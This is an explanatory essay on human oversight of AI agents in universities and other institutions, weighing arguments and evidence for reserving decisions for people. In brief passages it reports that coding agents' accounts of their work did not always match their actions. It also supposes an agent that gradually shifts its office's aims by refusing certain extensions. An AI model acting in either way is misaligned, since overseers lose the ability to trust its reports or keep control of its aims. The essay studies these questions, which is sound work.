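# Human judgement in the oversight of AI agents within institutions

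## AI agents at work in institutions and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and uses tools to act on other systems, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Universities, companies, hospitals and public bodies have begun to let agents send messages, change records, spend money and decide cases. Human oversight means the arrangements people use to set limits on an agent, monitor it, stop it, correct it and review what it did. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it. The deployer's staff do much of the daily oversight.

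### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text in reply to whatever it receives. The model alone can recommend a change to a record, but it needs the software around it, which engineers call the harness, to make the change. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, which are operations the model may request, such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model writes a request with the tool's name and the necessary details, and the harness runs it and returns the result as text. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also counts memory and planning among the core components. Memory lets the agent store and look up information from earlier interactions, and planning turns a goal into a series of steps.

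These parts run in a loop. The model chooses a step, calls a tool, and uses the result to choose the next step, until the task ends or a rule in the harness stops it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list many ways the loop can go wrong: the model may pick the wrong intermediate goal, fill in a tool's details incorrectly, fail to notice that a result is incomplete, or stop for the wrong reason. Because each step builds on the last result, an early mistake can carry through to the end.

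Zhu and Cai analyse an agent as a combination of the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They place the people whom the agent affects outside all four, because those people may bear the consequences without having delegated anything. Separating the parts is useful because a weak model with the password to the payments system can do much more damage than a strong model with no access to anything. A deployer that cannot alter the model can also often still alter what the harness permits.

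Much of the research on oversight developed around systems that give a person a single score or answer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a typical one, a tool that estimates the probability of a haemorrhage from a head scan. A radiologist looks at both the score and the scan before making the diagnosis, and so can catch a wrong score. An agent, by contrast, may take the action itself. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes this as a shift in who decides, with the agent handling most routine decisions and people handling exceptions, high risks and cases that require an understanding of context.

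Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent reasons while it runs, as Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications*. An agent can therefore deal with situations that nobody listed beforehand, but this also means that nobody has listed everything it might do, and no tester can check it all.

### An invented example: the student-support agent

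Suppose a university runs an agent to handle requests for deadline extensions. A student writes to explain why they need more time. The agent reads the request, looks up the student's enrolment, the deadline and any earlier extensions, and drafts a reply. It can then grant the request, refuse it, or refer it to a person. If it grants the request, it changes the deadline in the university's records and sends the reply. If it refuses, it sends the reply and closes the request.

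A student-support officer takes the cases the agent refers and can reopen any of the others. The head of student services writes the agent's instructions and runs the office. IT staff control which records the agent can read and which it can change. Lecturers see the new deadlines in their marking lists. An outside company developed the agent, and the university deploys it. The agent affects the students, who had no part in setting it up.

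### How widely institutions use agents

Official statistics cover AI use in general better than the use of agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only a tenth of the British businesses using AI described their use as extensive. The ONS breakdown covers language models, image tools, machine learning for data, and robotics, but it has no separate category for agents, so it doesn't measure how many firms let AI act by itself.

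Estimates of AI use also depend on who is asked. ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using AI, and found in its own data that 55% of employees in Great Britain use AI for work or education. Some of those employees may have started using AI tools on their own initiative, in which case their employers know less about how their staff use AI than they think.

*2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports that 35% of technology chiefs at American colleges called investment in agentic AI a high or essential priority, up from 28% a year earlier. Only 130 of the 2,379 people invited replied, and the margin of error is 8 percentage points, so the rise may be noise. The figure also doesn't show how many colleges are using agents. The growth in AI for administrative processes such as scheduling, from 21% of institutions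 to 40% in a year, looks more reliable, though it covers all kinds of AI. The largest group of respondents were still running pilots, and 19% said their institution had no formal process for governing AI.

Only 12% of the technology chiefs in the survey said that their institution used AI for planning and decision-making, but 32% of college presidents said so in a separate survey. The two groups may simply come from different colleges. Or leaders of the same institution may disagree about where it uses AI, which would matter for oversight.

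### What oversight asks of a person

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if harms become rarer or less severe, so an institution needs to do more than appoint someone to the role. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

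Several people may share the work of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct one report, a system designer may watch for a slow decline in accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer may insist on retraining. With agents, the overseer is often whoever is using the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that chatbot companies advise users to check important answers and that agents ask users for approval as they work, which makes it harder to distinguish users from overseers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that a wider range of people will oversee agents in less critical tasks. Handling extension requests could be one such task.

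A person in any of these roles is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Other weaknesses develop over time, such as approval fatigue (paying less attention after answering many requests for permission) and the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

### Where a person can enter

Zhu and Cai name seven positions that a person may take in relation to an agent's work. Each gives a different view of it.

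| Position | What the person can see | What the person may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The task, and the limits they think to write down | Cases that the instruction does not foresee |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, in outline | A wrong detail in a later step, such as the wrong recipient |
| Approving an action | One action and its details before it takes effect | How the action fits with those before and after it |
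| Watching | Actions as they happen | Which of several hundred actions matters |
| Stopping | Signs that something is going wrong now | Earlier effects that are already irreversible |
| Inspecting the result | The finished work | The route to it, and side effects elsewhere |
| Investigating afterwards | The record, the consequences and any complaints | Whatever the record leaves out |

Some gaps in oversight come from timing. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent takes an irreversible step before asking a person, that person is only being notified and has no control over the step. Other gaps depend on what records the system keeps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reviewing an agent later requires a record of its actions, not its predictions. A list of scores might be enough for a system that only produces scores.

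There is little evidence on how people use these positions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. The developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, some wrote general instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, and many drafted a plan with the agent, partly to avoid repairs later. They found it hard to know how much detail to give.

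Few of the developers watched the agent at work. Those who did mostly glanced at its log, and the agent's account of what it was doing did not always match what it did. One developer reported that correcting an agent that had gone off course did not work, so the only remedy was to stop it and start again. The developers discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other part of the work. They took longer to understand code they had not written, and they felt obliged to reread all of it after each correction. Some took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or a passed test as proof that the code was right.

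Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Agents also now take on much longer tasks than they did in the summer of 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't watch the agent work because they had split the work into small pieces that it finished quickly. That reason doesn't apply when an agent runs for a day. However, the developers were experienced and had automated tests and software that shows every changed line, while a support officer reading a polite refusal letter has no such tools.

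### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act before the system's action takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A system that carries out its suggestion only if someone approves has a gate, while one that goes ahead unless someone objects within a limited time has a switch. The two might look almost the same on a screen, but if the person is away, only the system with a switch will act.

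A person whose signature is required is in the loop even if they never read what they sign. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish a person's position from the quality of the oversight, which also depends on the person's information, abilities and authority. The same person can also be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In their example of a self-driving car, a person may be in the loop for lane changes, because they must confirm each one, but on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless they override it. Likewise, someone who approves an agent's plan is in the loop for the plan but at best on the loop for the dozens of actions that follow.

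People can be on the loop without watching a system live. Baum and Laux include people who review a system's work at intervals, and so can change only its later decisions, and people who set limits in advance and revise them as they learn how the system behaves. They think limits set in advance may still work for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for people to react. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses another term, over the loop, for people who set objectives and review overall performance. It also holds that a person cannot possibly approve each action in an agent's long task. That seems too strong as a general claim, since commercial agents do ask for approval as they work, though people may give each approval little thought.

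Writers use these terms inconsistently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, for instance, applies "human in the loop" to any arrangement in which the AI drives the decisions and calls on people selectively. An institution that promises a human in the loop may mean that a person must approve the agent's actions before it takes them, or only that a person can stop the agent.

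### Judgement, calculation and rules

Judgement is deciding a particular case when no rule settles it, and being able to give reasons for the decision. Counting the days between a request and a deadline is calculation, because the inputs and the method fix the answer. Giving three extra days to any student with a doctor's note takes slightly more, since someone has to establish that there is a note, but the rule then determines the outcome. A student who lost a week's work because their flat flooded may fit none of the university's rules, and somebody has to weigh the lost week against fairness to the students who handed in on time. An AI agent can answer both students in the same fluent prose, so an overseer cannot tell from the wording that no rule covered the second case. Automatic checks do not help much here either. According to Zhu and Cai, they work best on things like database fields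 and receipts, whereas an aim such as treating a person fairly generally cannot be reduced to a single test, so part of the assessment is left to accountable human judgement.

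## Arguments for keeping some decisions with people

A reserved decision is one that an institution does not let an agent make without a person. Some people defend reserved decisions because the agent may get them wrong, and the mistake would be too harmful or too hard to undo. Others argue that handing over these decisions would be wrong in principle, even if the agent never made a mistake. It matters which argument a policy relies on, because agents are improving quickly, and better agents weaken the first argument but not the second.

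The arguments also differ in how much they rule out. Some rule out only an agent that decides alone, so having a person check its decisions would answer the objection. Others rule out any role for the agent in forming the verdict, so a check at the end would not be enough, because the agent would already have helped form it.

### When mistakes cost too much

Most people would let an agent send a reminder but hesitate to let it expel a student. Four things seem to explain the difference: how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can reverse it, whether anyone would notice it, and how sure the institution is of the agent's error rate.

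Suppose the agent gets a certain kind of case wrong with probability p, and each mistake does an average harm of L. L is high if the harm is severe, if mistakes tend to go unnoticed, or if noticing them doesn't help because the damage is permanent. Checking a case before the decision takes effect costs c, and the person who checks catches a share k of the mistakes. The check is worth its cost if

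p × k × L > c

or, put differently, if the agent's error rate p is above c / (k × L).

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a student-support officer's time, costs £5 and catches half of the agent's mistakes. If wrongly granting a two-day extension does £8 of harm, the check isn't worth making even if the agent gets every case wrong, because it would cost £5 to prevent £4 of harm. Wrongly refusing a student whose mother has just died could lead to a failed module and a repeated year. If that harm comes to £2,000, the check is worth making as long as the agent errs in more than 0.5% of such cases. If the agent's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the check would no longer be worth making. These figures are invented, and some readers will object to putting any price on a grieving student's year. But anyone who defends the check only by its consequences has to accept that it wouldn't be worth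 making if the error rate were low enough.

In practice nobody knows an agent's error rate, and it is hard to measure for rare decisions. If an agent makes no mistakes in n cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 cases in a row without a mistake. A university that receives 40 bereavement requests a year would need 15 years to collect them, and by then it would have replaced the agent many times. So an agent might be good enough for a serious decision long before anyone could show that it was. The same is true of the officers, since nobody has tested them on 600 bereavement requests either.

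There are two reasons to set L higher than the harm of a single error would suggest. The first is that some mistakes go unnoticed. If the student-support agent grants too much time, lecturers may see the odd deadlines in their marking lists, but if it wrongly refuses a request, the student may give up and the university's records will show a closed case. The second is that an agent can repeat the same mistake in every case it handles, whereas an officer with an unusual view of which funerals qualify affects only that officer's cases.

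The calculation also depends on k, since a person who approves everything catches no errors, and one who overrules the agent when it was right can make the results worse. Arguments from consequences therefore support involving a person only where that person improves the decision. They apply to any decision with enough at stake, but they rule out only letting an agent decide alone, and only while the calculation favours involving a person.

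### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against a whole class of system because of its consequences. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, divide agents into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program. At the third, it chooses a tool and fills in the details, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

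To compare the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how each changes as people give up control. Some benefits grow, including the help an agent can give and the relevance of its results, but so do many risks. For example, an outsider who hijacks the agent can reach more systems. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can block some breaches in advance, but an agent that writes its own code may open a breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify this risk and recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

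They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case supports human checks when the people checking have other instruments to consult, which an overseer who sees only the agent's own account lacks.

For most institutions, the paper's conclusion rules out less than its title suggests. Its argument permits the student-support agent, which belongs on the fourth level because IT staff decide which tools exist and the agent decides which to use and when. The definition of the top level is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues' text describes a system that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only writing and running new code. A coding agent that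 works in a sealed test environment therefore meets only the table's definition. If the danger lies in overriding human control, whether an agent can exceed its constraints matters more than whether it can write and run code.

Mitchell and colleagues report several opposing views, among them that highly capable AI could offset human error and irrationality or help with problems such as hunger. They answer that even such an AI should remain under some human control. An objection more relevant to institutions is that their survey lists the risks of giving up control without comparing them with the risks of keeping it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, cites the case of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure, went back to human choices, and found defective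 pipes at a far lower rate. A list of the tool's risks would not have included this drop in detection.

The reply counts against any general rule that less autonomy is safer. It is a weaker objection to the narrow conclusion, because the Flint tool only identified pipes and could not override anyone. Mitchell and colleagues could call the tool a good example of what they recommend. But their argument depends on weighing consequences, and the balance can shift. In early 2025 they noted that technology companies were holding back from agents that could make purchases on their own, and institutions now let agents spend money.

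### Verdicts that nobody can check

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people should not delegate evaluations (verdicts on how good, bad or deserving something is) to machines. Robbins gives four reasons. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, and machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires. Machines that evaluate could also change people's values. Finally, people assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI can't supply.

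The first reason rests on a distinction in Robbins's *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) between algorithmic outputs that can be checked and those that can't. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy to find out whether it was right. If it classifies a job applicant as a good candidate, no such test exists. The applicant may do well in the job and still have been a poor choice, or a better applicant may have been passed over. Members of a hiring committee can also reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, and Robbins sees that disagreement as the substance of the decision. Extension requests raise both kinds of question. The university can check whether a funeral took place on Tuesday, but it has no test for whether a student's grief merits ten more days.

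Robbins finds two problems with the obvious response of requiring explanations for a machine's output, using methods such as SHAP, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the result. First, the patterns inside a machine-learning model may have no equivalent in human language, so nobody can tell whether an explanation of them is accurate. Second, even an accurate explanation would only identify a factor, and a committee wants to know why that factor should count. Robbins also cites an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning classified cases with or without SHAP explanations. The explanations confused them and did not improve their performance.

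This criticism applies more to scoring tools than to agents built on language models, which can write out reasons. The student-support agent could write that the funeral falls in the week of the deadline and that earlier students in the same position received ten days. An officer can assess those reasons on their merits without knowing what happened inside the model, much as an appeal panel assesses a committee's written reasons without knowing what its members were thinking. I think this considerably weakens Robbins's fourth reason.

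It does not answer the argument about moral agency, and it leaves some doubt about the reasons, because the agent could probably have written an equally fluent case for refusing.

Robbins's position is unusually strict because it rules out machines giving evaluative advice as well as making evaluative decisions. Human approval doesn't make a verdict acceptable if the machine should never have produced it. Robbins compares an algorithm in a hiring process to an extra committee member who names a criterion but can't say why it matters. Robbins's dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), gives an earlier, narrower version that concentrates on evaluations with morally significant consequences. Under either version, an agent may still collect facts and apply rules that people have written and can trace.

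### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks such as making judicial or psychiatric decisions, however capable computers become. He granted that computers could make these decisions and that some of them might be correct. But he thought that because a computer has not lived a human life, its intelligence is alien to human concerns, and it would decide on a basis that no human being should accept.

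Weizenbaum had in mind roles that call for respect, understanding and love between people. The argument assumes that a correct decision can still be wrong because of how the decider reached it. This is plausible for comforting the bereaved, where part of what matters is that somebody understood, but less so for working out a tax refund. Weizenbaum also argued from consequences, warning against uses of computers whose side effects are irreversible and not fully foreseeable. The two kinds of argument have therefore appeared together for half a century.

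*Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book, distinguishes reckoning, which is calculation in a broad sense, from judgement. The University of Toronto reports his definition of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith expects reckoning systems to change the world, but holds that AI as currently conceived is not close to producing a system capable of judgement. If some tasks need judgement and AI can only reckon, people should not leave those tasks to AI.

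Smith's argument is less permanent than Weizenbaum's because it is limited to AI "as currently conceived". A new kind of AI with ethical commitments of its own would satisfy Smith, but a string of correct answers would not. Smith's argument also allows the agent a larger role, since the agent can do the reckoning while a person judges.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised. It may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but it doesn't settle when an institution should use AI. The objection has force in an office that handles hundreds of requests a week. A tired officer who skims a letter and gives the usual answer isn't judging in Smith's sense, so if Smith's standard disqualifies the agent, it disqualifies that officer too. To base a policy on Smith's definition, one has to add that the officer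 could have judged, or that the university will give its officers time to judge.

### Judges who could stand where the judged stand

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) think it plausible for now that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect this defence of human judgement to weaken as technology improves. They look instead for a reason to keep decisions with people that would hold even if a machine decided better than any person.

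Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, and should be able, in some meaningful sense, to swap places with the people they decide about. A juror can think that, with worse luck, they might be the one on trial. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so they argue that it should not be a juror or a judge until it can be.

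The argument's main example is the criminal jury, and the argument is weaker for decisions less like a jury's. A student-support officer who rules on essay extensions will not need one, but has probably been a student, can lose a parent, and may one day ask an employer for leave. A student member of a misconduct panel is even closer to a juror. It is less clear whether a private company's customers can claim the same equality with the people who decide their cases, because the argument starts from what citizens of a democracy owe one another.

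In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that being able to imagine oneself in the other's place makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A university could instruct its agent to be lenient in hard cases, and the student would get the extra days. But the student would not get a decision by someone who could have held them to the rule and chose not to. This probably matters more when the student has done something wrong, such as cheating, and may need mercy than when their flat has flooded and they need more time.

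Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies most directly, arguing in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. It may therefore be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. For example, if people value role-reversibility because it restrains harsh judges, limits on sentences and a right of appeal might restrain an AI judge just as well. The reply fails if being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, and the two sides seem to disagree about whether it is.

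Role-reversibility allows an agent to summarise the evidence or find similar cases, but a person must actually make the decision. An officer who approves the agent's refusals without thinking about the students could in theory swap places with them, but that possibility has not influenced the result.

### The claimed right to a human decision

Another argument is that the affected person has a right to a human decision and is wronged if denied one. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others have endorsed such a right, usually as a right to have a person with final authority review an important automated decision. These endorsements make the claim politically important, but they don't justify it.

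Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the affected person's interests in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and wider effects on society. Huq thinks none of them supports such a right. Accuracy does not, because machines often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks that both can do. Huq sees a serious problem where errors fall more heavily on one race or sex, but argues that returning to human decisions would not solve it, because people also distribute their errors unequally.

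The argument from participation is harder to dismiss, since people may want a part in a decision even when it won't change the result. Huq tests this idea on American criminal trials, where the right to take part is especially strong. Most defendants choose a lawyer to speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that keep them at a distance from the judge. Huq infers that the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. Huq accepts that this is indirect evidence about morality, and admits to having no complete answer to the view that a state earns its citizens' allegiance partly by letting them take part. That view is close to the democratic premise behind role-reversibility.

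Another complaint is that a machine cannot take account of the reasons a person gives for correcting a fact or making an exception. This complaint is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2020. The tools Huq had in mind made predictions from past data. An agent can read a student's letter and respond to its contents, though the student may still want to know that a person read it.

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* states the idea more generally, as a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this the Better Decision Argument and describes how defenders of machines use it to weaken principles that seemed to require a human.

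The Better Decision Argument turns a claim of principle into a claim about consequences. It works well where people agree on what makes a decision better, as they might when predicting which pipes will leak. There may be no agreed measure for deciding how much time a grieving student deserves, and in that case Robbins's first reason still applies. Huq limits machine decisions to high-volume matters with enough past data to make good predictions, and allows that a person may have a legitimate complaint if a machine decides a question of "normative reasoning". Huq and Robbins therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

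People can choose not to use the right to a human decision, an option the other arguments don't give them. A student who writes at midnight may prefer an immediate answer from the agent to a human answer on Thursday. In the form that governments have endorsed, the right lets the agent decide first and a person make the final decision. That would have helped Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

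### Who may change an agent's aims

Accuracy is always measured against a standard that somebody has to set. This suggests another argument from principle, that only people or institutions may revise an agent's aims. People with authority give the agent its aims. At the university, the head of student services sets them and answers for them to the governors. Changing the aims requires that authority, which nobody has given to the agent. A good record doesn't confer it, because the record only shows how well the agent has served its existing aims.

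This argument applies to patterns of decisions rather than individual cases. Suppose a student-support office instructs its AI agent to help students in difficulty and to reduce the number who fail. The agent finds that students who ask for a fourth extension usually fail anyway, so it begins to refuse those requests. No single refusal breaks an instruction, but over a term the office shifts from helping students in difficulty to backing those most likely to pass. Someone who reviewed the refusals one at a time might never notice the change.

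The agent may still propose a change to an institution's aims, as long as a person with the authority to adopt it does so knowingly. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people can tell applying an aim from revising it, since deciding any hard case settles a little of what the aim means. Human officers also shift an institution's aims gradually in this way. A university can partly address the problem by delegating some discretion, for example by letting the agent choose any extension between two and five days while people decide the range.

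### Six decisions of the student-support agent

Suppose the university's rules allow two extra days on a first request and require the office to send medical evidence to an outside examiner in some cases. The two kinds of argument then sort six of the agent's possible decisions as follows.

| Decision | Arguments from consequences | Arguments from principle |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a deadline reminder | Agent alone | Agent alone |
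| Granting two days on a first request | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Giving a week to a student whose flat flooded, where no rule applies | Agent alone, once it has a good record | Person decides |
| Refusing a bereavement request | Person checks, until the error rate is demonstrably very low | Person decides, however good the agent |
| Reporting a suspected forged doctor's note | Person checks before the report goes out | Agent may pass on facts; person decides what they suggest |
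| Sending medical evidence to the outside examiner | Person confirms the recipient | Agent alone |

The clearest disagreements are over the flood and the medical evidence. Giving the flooded student an extra week does little harm, and the office can correct its practice next time if the agent is too generous. But the decision calls for judgement, which Robbins and Smith want to keep with people. Sending a file to an address that the rules specify requires no judgement about anyone, but if the agent picks the wrong address, a stranger has the student's medical history and nobody can take it back. If a university had people make only the decisions that require judgement, nobody would check for that mistake.

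In the suspected forgery, the matching reference number on two students' notes is a fact anyone can check, and Robbins would not object to an agent pointing it out. Concluding that a student has been dishonest, however, is an evaluation. If the concern is consequences, it may be enough for an officer to read the report before it goes out. Robbins would also want the report to leave out the agent's view of the student's honesty, because the officer would otherwise be checking a verdict that the agent should not have formed.

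Under both kinds of argument, a person should currently be involved in the bereavement request, but the arguments differ on what that person should do. If the worry is error, the agent can draft a refusal and an officer can check it. If Robbins is right, the officer should see the facts without a recommendation. Role-reversibility requires the officer to make the decision, not just approve it. The right to a human decision, in its usual form, would let the agent refuse at once and let the student ask a person to review the refusal. This helps only students who have the energy to ask.

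The university could also avoid most of these refusals by writing a generous rule, such as a week for any student who reports a death in the family. The agent could then grant those requests without an officer and refer requests for more time to one. Some students would get a week they didn't need, and somebody would still have to decide who counts as family.

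## Evidence that human judgement can make decisions worse

Institutions usually reserve a decision for a person because they expect the person to decide better. Psychologists and economists have tested this for about 70 years, at first by comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula, and more recently by studying people who can overrule a machine. The formula or machine often does better than the person. If the same is true of AI agents, reserving decisions for people may take staff time and lead to more mistakes.

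In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as a student's grades or whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly every study the rule did at least as well as the experts, even though some of the experts had interviewed the people they were assessing.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave part of the explanation in *Noise* (2021). Two judges often give different answers to the same case, and one judge may give different answers on different days. They call this scatter noise, and distinguish it from bias, which is how far the average answer is from the correct one. The two combine as follows:

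average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a student should get five extra days, and three officers would give one, five and nine. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is about 10.7. An agent that gave every such student three days would always be too strict, yet its squared error would be 4. A fixed formula has no noise, because the same inputs always produce the same answer, but an agent built on a language model has some, since it may answer two wordings of the same request differently.

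### When people can overrule a prediction

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A tool scored each defendant on facts such as age at first arrest and number of convictions, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

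Comparing the judges with the tool is hard because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. A strict judge will also see less misconduct than a lenient one, regardless of skill. However, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released.

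By overruling the tool, the judges raised the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

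*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that the more often managers overrode a hiring test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. The study covered 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and managers saw a green, yellow or red score for each. After a workplace introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred, and some often chose a yellow applicant over a green one. Across 445 managers, those whose rate of such exceptions was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6% less time. The available data on hourly output gave no sign that managers who made more exceptions were choosing faster workers.

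This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant might have done so only after every green one had declined. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who started work later. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only about 4% longer than yellow ones, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs.

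People may also follow or overrule a tool for reasons that have little to do with the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may have more explaining to do if things go wrong.

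### People and AI, together and apart

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise in creative work. They were also more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and there will be fewer of those tasks as AI improves.

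The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they predate current models and most agents. Later medical studies suggest that AI now often outperforms the people who might check it. In April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a test using real emergency patients' records. A reasoning model from OpenAI diagnosed the patients more accurately than two experienced physicians, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). The model worked only from text, whereas doctors normally see and hear the patient.

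Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2026 that its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed cases much more accurately than generalist physicians. The system has a language model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and the physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency admissions, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

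The cases were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the file has no result for a test, this model invents one that fits the rest of the case. A third model marks the final diagnosis.

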